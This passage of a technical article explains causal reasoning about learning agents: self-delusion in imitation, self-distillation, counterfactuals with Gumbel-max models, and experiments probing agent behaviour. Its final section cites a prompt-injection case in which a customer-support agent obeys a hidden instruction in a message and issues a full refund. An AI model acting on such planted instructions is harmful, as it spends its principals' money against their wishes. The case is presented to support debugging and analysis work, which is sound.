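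The model is a perfect predictor. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

Now the model chooses. It picks box 1 at random, adds this action to the sequence and predicts what comes next. Write θ for the box with the prize. If the model treats its action as it would treat the expert's, Bayes' rule gives:

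P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1

The model predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picks, and half of the time it finds a frog. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. Treating the action as an intervention removes the factor for how the expert would have chosen, so the prediction remains at 1/2:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = 1/2

The hidden fact caused the expert's choice but not the model's. In the greedy casino, by contrast, a gambler's inclination was useful evidence because the hidden conditions had influenced it.

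### How a losing machine becomes the favourite

The delusion affects only the prediction when there is one choice, but it also reduces the reward when the model acts again. In a second example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model has learned these probabilities but cannot observe which machine is best.

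Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The two possible updates are:

- Action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)
- Action as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

In the first update, machine 3 gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.030, and each of the others gets 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015. The probability that machine 3 is best is then 0.030/0.090, or 33%. In the second update, the weights are 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 and 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, which gives 0.05/0.65, or 8%. More losses on machine 3 widen the gap:

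| Losses on machine 3 | Probability that it is best, action as evidence | Action as intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.9% |

A loss on machine 3 should count against it by a factor of three, but the choice to play it counts in its favour by a factor of six. Machine 3 therefore looks better after every play, whether it wins or loses.

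Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of 20 plays for each method. When the model treated its actions as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of those, it played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 plays and won five times. When it treated its actions as interventions, it played the best machine at least eight times in the last ten plays of every run. These runs only illustrate the difference, which the arithmetic explains. Treating actions as interventions amounts to Thompson sampling, the bandit algorithm from the casino simulations.

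### Language models and their own words

A language model learns from text by people who knew things they did not write down. When it generates text, its earlier words become part of the input for the next ones. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that does not know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the training data, someone who named an author usually had a reason to, so the model may treat its own guess as evidence that Maxwell is the author and continue writing as though he were.

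Ortega and colleagues expect this effect to be small when other observations reveal the hidden fact, and large when they leave it uncertain. For example, if the prompt includes the paper's title page, a wrong guess is unlikely and easy to correct.

In their remedy, which they call counterfactual teaching, the model takes its own action and continues from there, but the training signal is the action the expert would have taken at that point. The expert must know the hidden fact. The expert must also be available during training, because a fixed record does not show what the same expert would have done after the model took a different action.

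Douglas and colleagues propose retraining the model on the results of its own actions, which doesn't require an expert. In their example, a trader with inside knowledge buys before a price rises and sells before it falls, so every trade in the record makes a profit. A model trained on this record without that knowledge predicts a profit from any trade but makes one only half the time. Once its own trades are in the training data, it learns the true rate. They prove that repeated retraining removes the delusion in their setting, and they found the same result in tests with small models on simple games.

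Retraining also corrects a related error, in which the model treats an action as evidence about how the agent will act later. In a game with three rounds, the player picks a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds win for certain, a heart in the first round wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. When players pick at random, only a third of the winners start with a diamond, because most players who start with one pick a heart later and lose. A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would always pick diamonds in the next two rounds and win. If it retrains repeatedly on its own winning games, it starts with a diamond 1/2 of the time, then 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9.

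*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports behaviour resembling the slot-machine example in language-model agents playing bandit problems with ten options. The small Gemma2 2B model tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its context, even when the rewards were low, and became more certain the more often the action appeared. The larger 27B model largely avoided this bias, though it explored too little. The paper attributes the bias to training on fixed text and suggests reinforcement learning as a remedy, which fits Douglas and colleagues' account. But a model that simply continues repetitive text would behave the same way, so the result is weak evidence for self-delusion in particular.

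### A teacher that has seen the solution

The tail-light problem also occurs in on-policy self-distillation, a recent method for training language models. One model acts as both teacher and student. The student receives a mathematics problem and writes an answer. The teacher also receives the worked solution, and at each point in the student's answer it gives probabilities for the next word. The student then learns to match these probabilities.

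Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove that a student can at best match the teacher's average over the solutions that are possible given what the student sees. The clone that brakes in 30% of moments likewise averages over the possible states of the tail lights. Some mismatch with the teacher remains whenever the solution affects the teacher's next word in a way that the student's text does not reveal.

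One experiment measured the teacher's advantage by cutting off the student's answers partway and having the teacher and the student each continue them. When the original answer had failed, a model with 1.7 billion parameters reached the right result 77% of the time as the teacher, with the solution, and 37% as the student, without it. When the original answer had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. But about 70% of the training came from answers that never reached a correct result, where the teacher relied most on information the student did not have. The average gain from standard self-distillation fell from 3.05 percentage points for this model to 0.14 for one with 8 billion parameters.

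When Hossain and colleagues trained mostly on answers that had reached the right result, all three model sizes gained between 3.2 and 3.8 points. The imitation gap may not be the only reason. Most of the unsuccessful answers ran out of space before they finished, so the new method also gave the student more examples of complete solutions.

The teacher's confidence can also harm the student. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review experiments in which self-distillation lowered scores by up to 17% in models trained to reason at length. A teacher that has the answer doesn't need to write "wait" or "maybe" and try another approach. The student learns to leave out these steps, although it still needs them. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) also finds that the method can suppress expressions of uncertainty, and warns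 that this may lead to confident wrong answers.

Robert and Qader take a rule of thumb from robotics that giving the teacher extra information is safe if the student can reconstruct that information from its own observations. A car with a camera can learn from a teacher that knows the exact positions of other cars, because the camera shows where they are. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) cites a similar result for language models, in which self-distillation works when the hidden information is a rule that applies to many inputs, because the student can learn the rule during training. It fails when the hidden information is the answer to a single problem.

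## What would have happened: counterfactual questions about a single episode

An offline learner or an imitator needs to know how actions turn out over many cases, while a counterfactual question concerns a single episode. For example, a player who passed the ball moments before the team scored may want to know whether an immediate shot would have gone in. Unlike a forecast, the answer can use the result of the episode as evidence about hidden conditions. But it also depends on details of the environment that even a perfect experiment does not reveal.

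### Three questions about one shot

Schulte and Poupart divide Pearl's counterfactual level in two, which leaves three different questions about the effect of an action:

- **Average effect:** how often does a shot score in this situation? This is P(y | o, do(a)), where o is what the learner observes.
- **What-if:** given that the player chose to pass, how likely was a shot to score? This is P(Y_a = y | o, X = x′), where x′ is the action the player chose.
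- **Hindsight:** given that the player chose to pass and that y′ then happened, how likely was a shot to score? This is P(Y_a = y | o, X = x′, Y = y′).

The coach without health data gets different answers to the average and what-if questions. On average, an ordered shot from close range scores one time in four. But a player who is close to the goal and chooses not to shoot must be unhealthy, so a shot at that moment would have had no chance of scoring.

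For the player, who knows their own health and position, both answers are one half, because the player's choice gives no further information about the goalie. The player can therefore answer what-if questions with ordinary conditional probabilities, but hindsight questions require more, even for an agent that learns online.

### Infer, change, predict

Suppose the player is healthy and close to the goal but passes. This player would normally shoot, so let the pass be an experiment that a coin toss decided. In Schulte and Poupart's model, the team keeps the ball after a pass half of the time, and the player then shoots from close range. The goalie's health stays the same throughout. This time the team keeps the ball and the later shot scores. Pearl's procedure for finding out whether the earlier shot would have scored has three steps:

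1. **Infer the hidden factors.** Before the play, the goalie was unhealthy with probability 1/2. Only a shot against an unhealthy goalie scores, so after the goal this probability is 1.
2. **Change the action.** Replace the pass with a shot, and leave the rest of the model as it is.
3. **Predict.** Run the changed model with the inferred goalie. A healthy player who shoots at an unhealthy goalie from close range scores, so the probability is 1.

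An ordinary prediction skips the first step and gives 1/2.

If the later shot had missed, the goalie would have been healthy and the earlier shot would have missed too, so the answer would be 0. If the team had lost the ball after the pass, the player would have learned nothing about the goalie, and the answer would still be 1/2. A goal, a miss and a lost ball have probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so the average of the hindsight answers is 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2, which must equal the average effect.

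The procedure gives a definite answer here because the model specifies how the goalie's health affects any shot. Most records of an agent's behaviour come without such a model.

### What a perfect experiment leaves open

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, 0 and 1. Experimenters have randomised the choice in millions of episodes, so they know that each action wins half the time. In one episode, the agent takes action 0 and wins. Would action 1 also have won in that episode?

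Let U be a hidden coin toss that comes up 1 or 0, and let R be the reward. Two models fit the experiment equally well:

| Model | Reward for action 0 | Reward for action 1 | After a win with action 0, would action 1 have won? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared luck | R = U | R = U | Always |
| Opposite luck | R = U | R = 1 − U | Never |

Luck can be shared between actions or opposite. A slot machine has shared luck if it is set in advance to win or lose on the next play, whichever button the gambler presses. The two boxes with a prize and a frog have opposite luck, because if one contains the prize, the other contains the frog.

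The experimenters chose the actions at random, so there is no confounding here. But each episode shows the reward of only one action, and the two models differ only in how the rewards of both actions are related. More episodes therefore cannot distinguish the models, though looking inside the mechanism can, for example by opening the other box.

Experiments narrow the answer if the success rates are far from one half. Suppose action 0 wins in 90 of 100 episodes and action 1 would win in 80. Action 0 loses in only ten episodes, so between 70 and 80 of action 1's wins fall in episodes that action 0 also wins. After a win with action 0, the probability that action 1 would have won is therefore between 70/90 (78%) and 80/90 (89%). For the coin, the same reasoning gives a range from 0% to 100%.

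### The Gumbel-max model

Choosing a single answer takes an assumption about the mechanism. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, propose one that they call counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome i occurred. Write p for the probabilities of the outcomes under the action taken and p′ for their probabilities under the other action. The other action could have led to a different outcome j only if

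p′_j / p_j > p′_i / p_i

In words, switching actions must favour outcome j more than it favours the outcome that occurred. In the coin example both ratios are 1, so the assumption implies shared luck, and a win stays a win. The assumption is wrong for the two boxes, because it implies that someone who found the prize in one box would also have found it in the other. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that such assumptions cannot be tested with data, and defend theirs on the grounds that it matches causal intuition.

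They illustrate the intuition with four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the action taken | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Probability under the other action | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Ratio | 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 2.5 |

Suppose outcome 2 occurred. One simple way to produce these probabilities is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into four intervals, one for each outcome, and see which interval a random number falls in. If the intervals are in numerical order, the same random number would have led to outcome 3 under the other action. This is odd, because the other action makes outcome 3 less likely and outcome 2 no less likely. Swapping the last two intervals changes the answer to outcome 4. Stability rules out outcome 3 but still allows both 2 and 4.

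Oberst and Sontag therefore specify a full mechanism, the Gumbel-max model. For each outcome j, it draws an independent random number g_j from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail. The outcome that occurs is the one with the highest value of

log p_j + g_j

This rule picks each outcome with exactly the right probability. To answer a counterfactual question, the analyst samples sets of random numbers that would have produced the recorded outcome, keeps those numbers fixed, replaces p with p′, and sees which outcome comes first. In the example, this is outcome 2 with probability 77% and outcome 4 with probability 23%.

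### Finding the fault in a sepsis policy

Oberst and Sontag tried the model in the sepsis simulator mentioned earlier and hid glucose levels and diabetes status from the learner. Each simulated patient has four vital signs, and at every step a policy can switch antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation on or off. A patient goes home when all four signs are normal and all treatment has stopped, and dies if three or more signs are abnormal at once. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose levels fluctuate.

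The behaviour policy used complete information about the patients and was close to optimal. The learner estimated a model of the environment from the records of 1,000 patients and computed the best policy for that model. Two standard evaluation methods, weighted importance sampling and simulation with the learned model, both rated the new policy above the behaviour policy, although it was actually worse.

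The counterfactual analysis produced the same overly optimistic average, but it also predicted an outcome for each patient. Each prediction was based on five imagined courses of treatment that matched the real one until the two policies first disagreed. Oberst and Sontag sorted the patients by what had happened and what would supposedly have happened under the new policy. About 10% had died but, according to the predictions, would most likely have gone home.

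A doctor can check such a claim against the patient's chart. In Oberst and Sontag's example, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The learned model had no glucose data, and in most of its records patients went home once the other three signs were normal and treatment stopped.

The imagined recoveries were useful because a doctor could recognise that they were wrong. The missing glucose data caused the error, so the experiment does not test whether the Gumbel-max assumption is true. A reviewer without that data might have accepted the recoveries as real.

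### Bounds over all compatible models

An analyst who doesn't want to rely on one mechanism can calculate the range of answers over all of them. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) derives exact formulas for this range at each step of an episode. Earlier methods had to solve an optimisation problem that grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. The new formulas were 4 to 251 times as fast as the Gumbel-max calculation.

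Two further assumptions, counterfactual stability and counterfactual monotonicity, are normally added to narrow the range of possible counterfactual answers. Monotonicity requires that an outcome that occurred should not become less likely than usual under a different action, and that an outcome that could have occurred but did not should not become more likely. The Gumbel-max model can violate monotonicity. In one example, it raises the probability of an outcome that did not occur from 60% to 65%. However, monotonicity gives the wrong answer when there are two boxes and finding the prize in one makes finding it in the other impossible.

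In the sepsis simulator, the range averaged 14 percentage points wide with or without the assumptions, excluding transitions that the analysis ruled out. In a small navigation task where moves often went wrong, it averaged 65 points without the assumptions and 55 with them. Ranges that wide soon become uninformative over several steps.

Lally and colleagues then searched for policies that would have done well in the worst case. Across 100 recorded sepsis episodes, their policies had an average worst-case value of 1,660, compared with −85 for policies based on the Gumbel-max model. Some advantage was certain, since only their method was designed to maximise worst-case value. However, in one sepsis episode that had ended badly, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average over the compatible models.

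### A language-model agent with a different request

Unlike a hospital, a program can record the random numbers it uses. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) uses this to answer counterfactual questions about a language-model agent that configures a 5G base station. An operator types a request, such as a test with eight users and a certain way of sharing capacity among them. The agent turns the request into a configuration, the network runs it and returns measurements of speed and delay, and the agent writes a report. The operator then wants to know what the report would have been if the request had been different.

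The method follows Pearl's three steps:

1. The agent's random numbers are already on record, because it uses the Gumbel-max rule to pick each word. The network's random conditions are not. A neural network infers them from the measurements, after training on runs of a simplified simulator.
2. The operator's new request replaces the old one.
3. The agent runs again with its old random numbers and may now choose a different configuration. The simulator runs this configuration under the inferred conditions, and the agent writes a new report.

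Farzaneh and colleagues tested the method on 100 cases with an agent built on Llama 3 8B, a small language model. To get the correct answers, they reran an emulated network, which stood in for the real one, with the new request and the same random seed, the number that fixes all of a program's random draws. GPT-4 then judged which of three reports was closest to the correct one. It chose the counterfactual report in 92 cases, a report from a fresh run of the emulated network in eight, and a report from a fresh run of the simplified simulator in none. The average error in predicted speeds was 0.15 for the counterfactual method and 0.28 for the fresh run of the emulated network.

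The fresh run used the more realistic network and still did worse, because its random events were different. Realism also mattered, as the errors fell at each of the four stages in which Farzaneh and colleagues made the simulator more like the emulated network.

They also developed a version that gives the operator a set of possible reports. They calibrate it on cases with known answers so that the set contains at least one acceptable report as often as the operator requires. This guarantee covers new cases that resemble the calibration cases. A report is acceptable if it is close to what a rerun with the same seed would give.

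### What the same seed establishes

Rerunning a program with the same seed but a different action shows what the program would have done with the same random numbers. This answers a counterfactual question about the program itself. It also removes differences due to luck, so an engineer needs fewer runs to detect a small effect.

A simulator's answer to a counterfactual question may not carry over to the system it imitates. Suppose two simulators both draw a random number between 0 and 1. In the first, either action wins if the number is below 0.5. In the second, action 0 wins below 0.5 and action 1 wins above it. Each action wins half the time in both simulators, and both could match a real machine perfectly in every experiment. But after a win with action 0, a rerun with the same seed and action 1 wins in the first simulator and loses in the second. The results differ because of how the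 programmer mapped random numbers to outcomes, perhaps without noticing that this was a choice.

In a language model, the Gumbel-max rule and the interval method also pick words with the same probabilities but can give different texts when someone changes the prompt and keeps the seed. Farzaneh and colleagues chose the Gumbel-max rule because, according to earlier research, it keeps the new text close to the original after a small change in the prompt.

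Reusing a seed can also fail to reproduce the same random conditions within one program. If a network simulator draws a number for each data packet and the new configuration sends one extra packet early on, every later packet gets a different number than it got in the original run. To avoid this, the programmer has to tie each random number to a particular event, such as the signal strength at a given place and time.

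Lally, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models*, which is that the usual models treat all randomness as a hidden factor with a definite value. In their alternative, lasting hidden factors such as a patient's diabetes carry over to the imagined episode, but pure chance does not. Repeating the same action in the same state would have given the same result, while a different action would have had a new random draw. If the coin in the earlier example is pure chance, the probability that action 1 would have won is 1/2, rather than 1 or 0. The player's inference about the goalie is unaffected, since the goalie's health was a fact at the time of the first shot.

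### Learning needs averages

An agent that learns from rewards has to work out how much its action contributed to a result, a problem known as credit assignment. The agent only needs the right answer on average, so it doesn't have to know what would have happened in a particular episode if it had acted differently.

The coin example shows why. Suppose the agent always takes action 0 and estimates its benefit by subtracting the reward that action 1 would have earned:

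| How the agent imagines action 1 | Possible differences | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared luck | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New, independent luck | −1, 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Opposite luck | −1 or 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three methods correctly find no average difference between the actions. They disagree about every episode, but this affects learning only through the amount of noise.

In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy in the direction that increases its expected return. Their algorithm compares each recorded episode with imagined episodes with the same luck but different actions. The adjustments are correct on average under any causal model that reproduces the environment's transition probabilities, as long as the agent calculates the counterfactuals exactly. Models in which luck affects all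 actions in much the same way make the adjustments less noisy, while models in which luck helps one action and hurts another can make them noisier.

One test of this used a browser game in which a dinosaur has to avoid cacti and birds. Agents hit 3.8% of obstacles after training with a learned model that kept the obstacles the same, and 7.9% after training with independently generated futures. The 7.9% figure has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points over 15 training runs, so a few failed runs probably explain much of the gap.

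Evaluating a policy also requires only averages. Oberst and Sontag prove that the counterfactual returns for all recorded episodes average to the policy's expected return if the model's probabilities are right. In a navigation task where Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti knew the true return, the Gumbel-max estimate came close to it. This result is a good test of the average, but it isn't evidence about any single episode, because the opposite-luck model would pass the same kind of test.

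### Reviewing decisions and assigning blame

A decision is good if its average effects are good, given what the agent could observe at the time. A bet with favourable odds is therefore a good bet even if it loses. Whether the decision caused a particular loss is a separate question, asked in hindsight. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a driver who asks whether braking hard prevented an accident.

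A reviewer looking for cases to examine more closely can use a single assumed model, as in the sepsis simulator, because an expert checks the result. A claim that one different action would have prevented a failure needs stronger support. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, search for the smallest set of changed actions that would have reached a target return under every compatible mechanism. They also allow for errors in the estimated transition probabilities. The best estimate may imply that a different dose would have prevented a patient's death, while other estimates that fit the data equally well imply death at either dose.

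Blame is often defined by what would have happened otherwise. Oberst and Sontag point out that in a malpractice case, the patient's side must show that the injury would not have occurred "but for" the substandard care. Robins faced a similar question in workers' compensation cases.

Average effects can sometimes answer a counterfactual question about a single case. Suppose that, in an unconfounded comparison, 30 of 100 patients die with negligent care and 10 of 100 with proper care. At most 10 of the 30 would also have died with proper care, so the probability that a patient who died after negligent care would have survived with proper care is at least 20/30, or 67%. That is enough for a court that asks whether negligence more likely than not caused the death.

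If negligent care kills 15 patients instead of 30, the range is from 5/15, or 33%, to 100%, and a larger trial would not narrow it. Under counterfactual stability, the figure is 33%, because the assumption implies that proper care never kills a patient who would have survived negligent care. If proper care sometimes does kill such patients, for example through a drug that a few cannot tolerate, the true figure is higher and could be above one half.

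## Experiments on agents: the decision as outcome and the environment as treatment

Engineers who review an agent's behaviour often ask what caused an action. The action is then the outcome rather than the treatment, and the treatment is a feature of the environment, such as the location of a reward. The confounder is whatever makes that feature vary together with others that might also influence the action.

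Suppose the can robot searches more often when the office is busy. It may be responding to the people, to their noise or to the lights they switch on. If these always occur together, an engineer cannot tell from the log which one affects the robot's decision. She can test the effect of the lights by switching them on in an empty office.

Such experiments are easier to run on programs than on patients because a simulator can return an agent to exactly the same situation, change one thing and let the agent continue. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this approach at DeepMind with six small experiments, reported in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*. Their agents were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning in simple grid worlds. The researchers changed the agents' surroundings and behaviour but did not look inside the networks.

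### The grass-sand maze

The first experiment uses a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm. The floor is either grass or sand, and in the original mazes each floor type always goes with the same pill location. An agent can therefore find the pill either by looking for it or by choosing an arm based on the floor type. Agent A trained only in the original mazes, while agent B trained in all four combinations of floor and location.

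Both agents reached the pill more than 98% of the time in the original mazes. The researchers then varied the pill's location independently of the floor and tested the effect of the floor itself. They estimated the probabilities from 1,000 runs.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the pill in the original mazes | 98.7% to 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Goes to the pill when its location is independent of the floor | 47.3% to 53.6% | 99.6% |
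| Goes to the side that matches the floor, wherever the pill is | 98.7% to 99.6% | 49.7% to 51.5% |

Agent A follows the floor and agent B follows the pill. In the original mazes, a back-door path connects the pill's location to the agent's choice:

pill location ← maze design → floor → choice

Adjusting for the floor would block this path. For the left arm, the adjustment formula is:

P(goes left | do(pill left)) = Σ_f P(goes left | pill left, floor f) P(floor f)

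The formula requires knowing what the agent does when the pill is on the left but the floor is the type normally paired with a pill on the right. The original mazes contain no such case, so overlap fails, as it did in the clinic where age alone decided the treatment. In the missing case, an agent that follows the pill would always go left, and one that follows the floor never would. If both floors are equally common, the formula gives a 100% chance of going left for the first agent and 50% for the second. More runs in the original mazes would not show which answer is right, because both fit those runs perfectly.

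Moving the pill at random supplies the missing cases. It works even if the analyst has never considered the floor, because random placement breaks the link between the pill and every other feature of the maze. But that analyst would learn only that agent A ignores the pill, not what it follows instead. Déletang and colleagues warn that finding out what the agent follows can be much harder, since few misleading features are as easy to spot as a floor.

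### The other five experiments

The second experiment tests whether an agent uses its memory. A tile at the start of a wide corridor indicates which way to turn at the end, and the agent can see only one tile around itself. One agent had a memory and the other did not, yet both turned the correct way at least 97.7% of the time. Near the end of the corridor, the researchers pushed each agent to the opposite wall. The agent with a memory still reached the correct side 99.6% of the time, but the agent without one did so only 10.7% of the time for one cue and 0.4% for the other. The agent without a memory had been using its position in the corridor instead.

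The third experiment concerns generalisation. Two agents learned to collect a reward in a square room, but one trained only with rewards in the southern part. This agent succeeded 96.5% of the time in tests that also used southern rewards. When the researchers moved the reward, its success rate was 98.6% in the south, 71.1% in the west, 50.7% in the east and 23.0% in the north. The other agent succeeded about 99% of the time everywhere.

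In the fourth, the analyst sees an unknown agent act only once and cannot rerun it. Two rooms each contain a red and a green pill, and only one room's gate is open. The agent takes the red pill, and the analyst wants to know whether it would also have taken the red one if the other gate had been open instead. Déletang and colleagues trained one agent to prefer red and another to prefer green, and assumed beforehand that the unknown agent was equally likely to be either type. Given that it took the red pill, the probability that it would have chosen red in the other room was 99.2%.

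This answer depends on which types of agent the analyst considers possible. Suppose there were a third, equally common type that takes red in the first room and green in the other. An agent that took the red pill in the first room could then be a lover of red or one of this third type, so the probability of red in the other room would be only one half. Déletang and colleagues accept that without a suitable reference population, such counterfactual claims have no meaningful basis.

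The fifth experiment has two agents, blue and red, that step left or right at the same moment. One leads by choosing at random, and the other tries to copy it but occasionally moves at random. Watching them does not reveal which one leads, so the researchers forced red to step left. If blue leads, it still moves either way with equal probability, but if red leads, blue follows about nine times in ten. When blue moves right, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 83% that blue is the leader, close to the reported 82.3%. When blue moves left, the probability falls to 36.1%. One push is weak evidence if blue follows, but if blue followed on ten pushes in a row, the chance that it leads would be less than 1%.

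In the sixth experiment, the researchers traced a decision through an intermediate step. An agent must reach a reward behind a door that is sometimes closed and can be opened with a key. Agent A often leaves the key if the door is open, while agent B always collects it. In ordinary runs, agent A succeeds 97.4% of the time with the key and 98.9% without it, so the reward seems unrelated to the key. The door is a confounder because an open door makes agent A more likely to leave the key and also makes the key unnecessary. When the researchers controlled whether agent A had the key, its success rate was 97.9% with the key and 49.7% without it.

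They also set the door. Agent A took the key 99.8% of the time when the door was closed and 51.3% when it was open, while agent B took it over 99% of the time in both cases. Combining the two results gives the effect of the door through agent A's decision about the key:

- Decides as if the door were closed: 0.998 × 0.979 + 0.002 × 0.497 = 0.978
- Decides as if the door were open: 0.513 × 0.979 + 0.487 × 0.497 = 0.744

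The second figure is how often agent A would succeed if it decided about the key as though the door were open, while the actual door was sometimes closed. This is different from its success rate when the door is actually open, which is 99.5%. The difference of 23 percentage points between the first and second figures shows that agent A's decision responds to the door in a way that affects its reward. For agent B, the difference is 0.1 percentage points.

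In these experiments the researchers knew how the agents had been trained, so they could check that the method gave sensible answers. With an unfamiliar agent, someone has to guess which features might matter. Déletang and colleagues describe this as labour-intensive and see no clear way to automate it. They also give no confidence intervals, and warn that estimates from limited samples could understate the probability of failure.

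### Disturbing an agent's actions to find patterns

In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) automate part of the search. They let a trained agent act, add a small random shift to each action before it takes effect, and record the total reward. Here the action is again the treatment, but the purpose is still to explain the agent. Because the shifts are random, no hidden state can influence them.

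An algorithm then compresses the whole episode into a causal model with only two variables. One is the total reward Y. The other is a single cause Z, a score that summarises the states and actions:

Y = αZ + noise

The algorithm searches for a score that makes the small model respond to the shifts almost as the full system does. Each variable at each time step contributes separately to Z, so an engineer can plot which values at which moments are associated with success.

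On a simulated pendulum that the agent had to swing upright, the method showed that one policy did better when swinging clockwise from the lower right than anticlockwise from the lower left. The physics is the same in both directions, so this was a bias in the policy. A second policy let the pendulum tip over at the top and then swung it all the way round. According to the learned model, more torque in the negative direction near the end would have helped keep it upright.

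A harder test used a simulated table-tennis robot, an arm with four joints and artificial muscles driven by air pressure. The robot did well if it swung back before the ball arrived and forward as the ball arrived, and badly if it swung forward too early. It also had more trouble with balls that travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced close to the net. To check the findings about the ball, Kekić and colleagues plotted 400 balls that the robot had missed. More of them passed above the racket than below it, and more passed on the outer side than on the inner side.

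The researchers disturbed the robot's muscles but not the ball, so the findings about difficult balls come from natural variation between shots. These findings are useful for choosing what to practise, but they don't show whether the robot misjudges those balls or has trouble reaching them.

Kekić and colleagues prove that, for one class of systems, a summary that exactly matches the full system's responses is unique except for its scale and starting point. The table-tennis summary is only an approximation, so the proof does not rule out another summary that fits about as well.

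### Models that imitate the agent

Another approach learns a causal graph from recorded play. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) applies it to MicroRTS, a simple strategy game in which two players gather resources, build units and fight. Experts choose the variables, such as the number of barracks or long-range fighters on each side. For each pair of variables, a statistical model estimates how the first affects the change in the second, given the others. The graph gets an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimated effects lie on the same side of zero. The time step is one of the variables, because units that tend to appear at the same stage of the game could otherwise seem to cause each other.

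Zhang and colleagues tested whether such causal models could predict what an agent would do. In a small version of MicroRTS, the models were right 86.0% of the time, compared with 80.3% for a decision tree, an ordinary prediction method that ignores causes. The decision tree did better in CartPole, a simple balancing task, with 94.1% against 91.4%. Eight experienced strategy-game players were also asked to predict what would happen next. They answered all eight questions correctly with the causal models, but only four of eight when they could only review earlier states and see which features were associated with the agent's behaviour. This result is encouraging, but it rests on very little data.

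Prediction is also a weak test of a causal explanation. In the original grass-sand mazes, the rule "go to the side that matches the floor" predicts agent B's choices 99.6% of the time, even though agent B ignores the floor. The arrows in the graphs assume that the chosen variables include all confounders. The researchers simulated one change suggested by a graph, building more heavy fighters, and one of these destroyed an enemy heavy fighter, but a single success in one game cannot confirm the rest of the graph.

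Zhang and colleagues say that their graphs model the policy's behaviour and do not recover its internal reasoning or neural computations. Two agents that play the same moves for different reasons would produce the same graph.

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma et al., 2026) measures how much prediction and causation can differ in a policy that flies one simulated aircraft behind another. Each explanation names two of four concepts, such as "lead pursuit" and "climb", one from each of two pairs. An earlier method identified the right concept in 91% of cases for one pair and 98% for the other. The researchers then swapped the policy's internal representations of individual concepts between similar flight situations and measured how the steering commands changed. The concepts named in the explanation accounted for only 50% of the total effect on the commands,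 about what one would expect if all four concepts mattered equally whether or not they applied.

Their method trains the network so that absent concepts have little influence, and the named concepts then carried 94.5% of the effect. Accurate labels alone did not ensure this. In another test, making 10% of the training labels wrong lowered the share from 97% to 72%, while the accuracy of the concepts stayed at about 96%. These figures are for a new network built on top of the original one to imitate its task performance. They show that the new network uses the concepts, but the original policy may still produce the same commands in another way.

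### Shopping agents: randomising what the agent sees

Researchers can test language-model agents in the same way as the agents in the mazes. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes an experiment with a mock shopping page that shows eight products. For each type of product, the researchers created 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the positions, assigned labels such as "Sponsored" at random, and changed the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Shuffling the positions removes a source of confounding. In a real store, popular products may appear higher on the page, so an agent that favours quality could seem to favour the top position.

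*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports more than 80,000 trials with 17 language models, and uses both matching and random changes. When the researchers gave the products equal ratings, the models responded much more strongly to price. When they also made prices equal, the apparent effect of price largely disappeared. The models were therefore responding to the price itself, not to some other quality that cheap products shared.

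### Replaying a failed run

A developer cannot learn from average effects why one run went wrong. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The decision that led to the refund came in the second step, before the refund was issued. Reading the record is an unreliable way to find the step that caused a failure. On Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs, the best language-model judges identified the right step only about 14% of the time.

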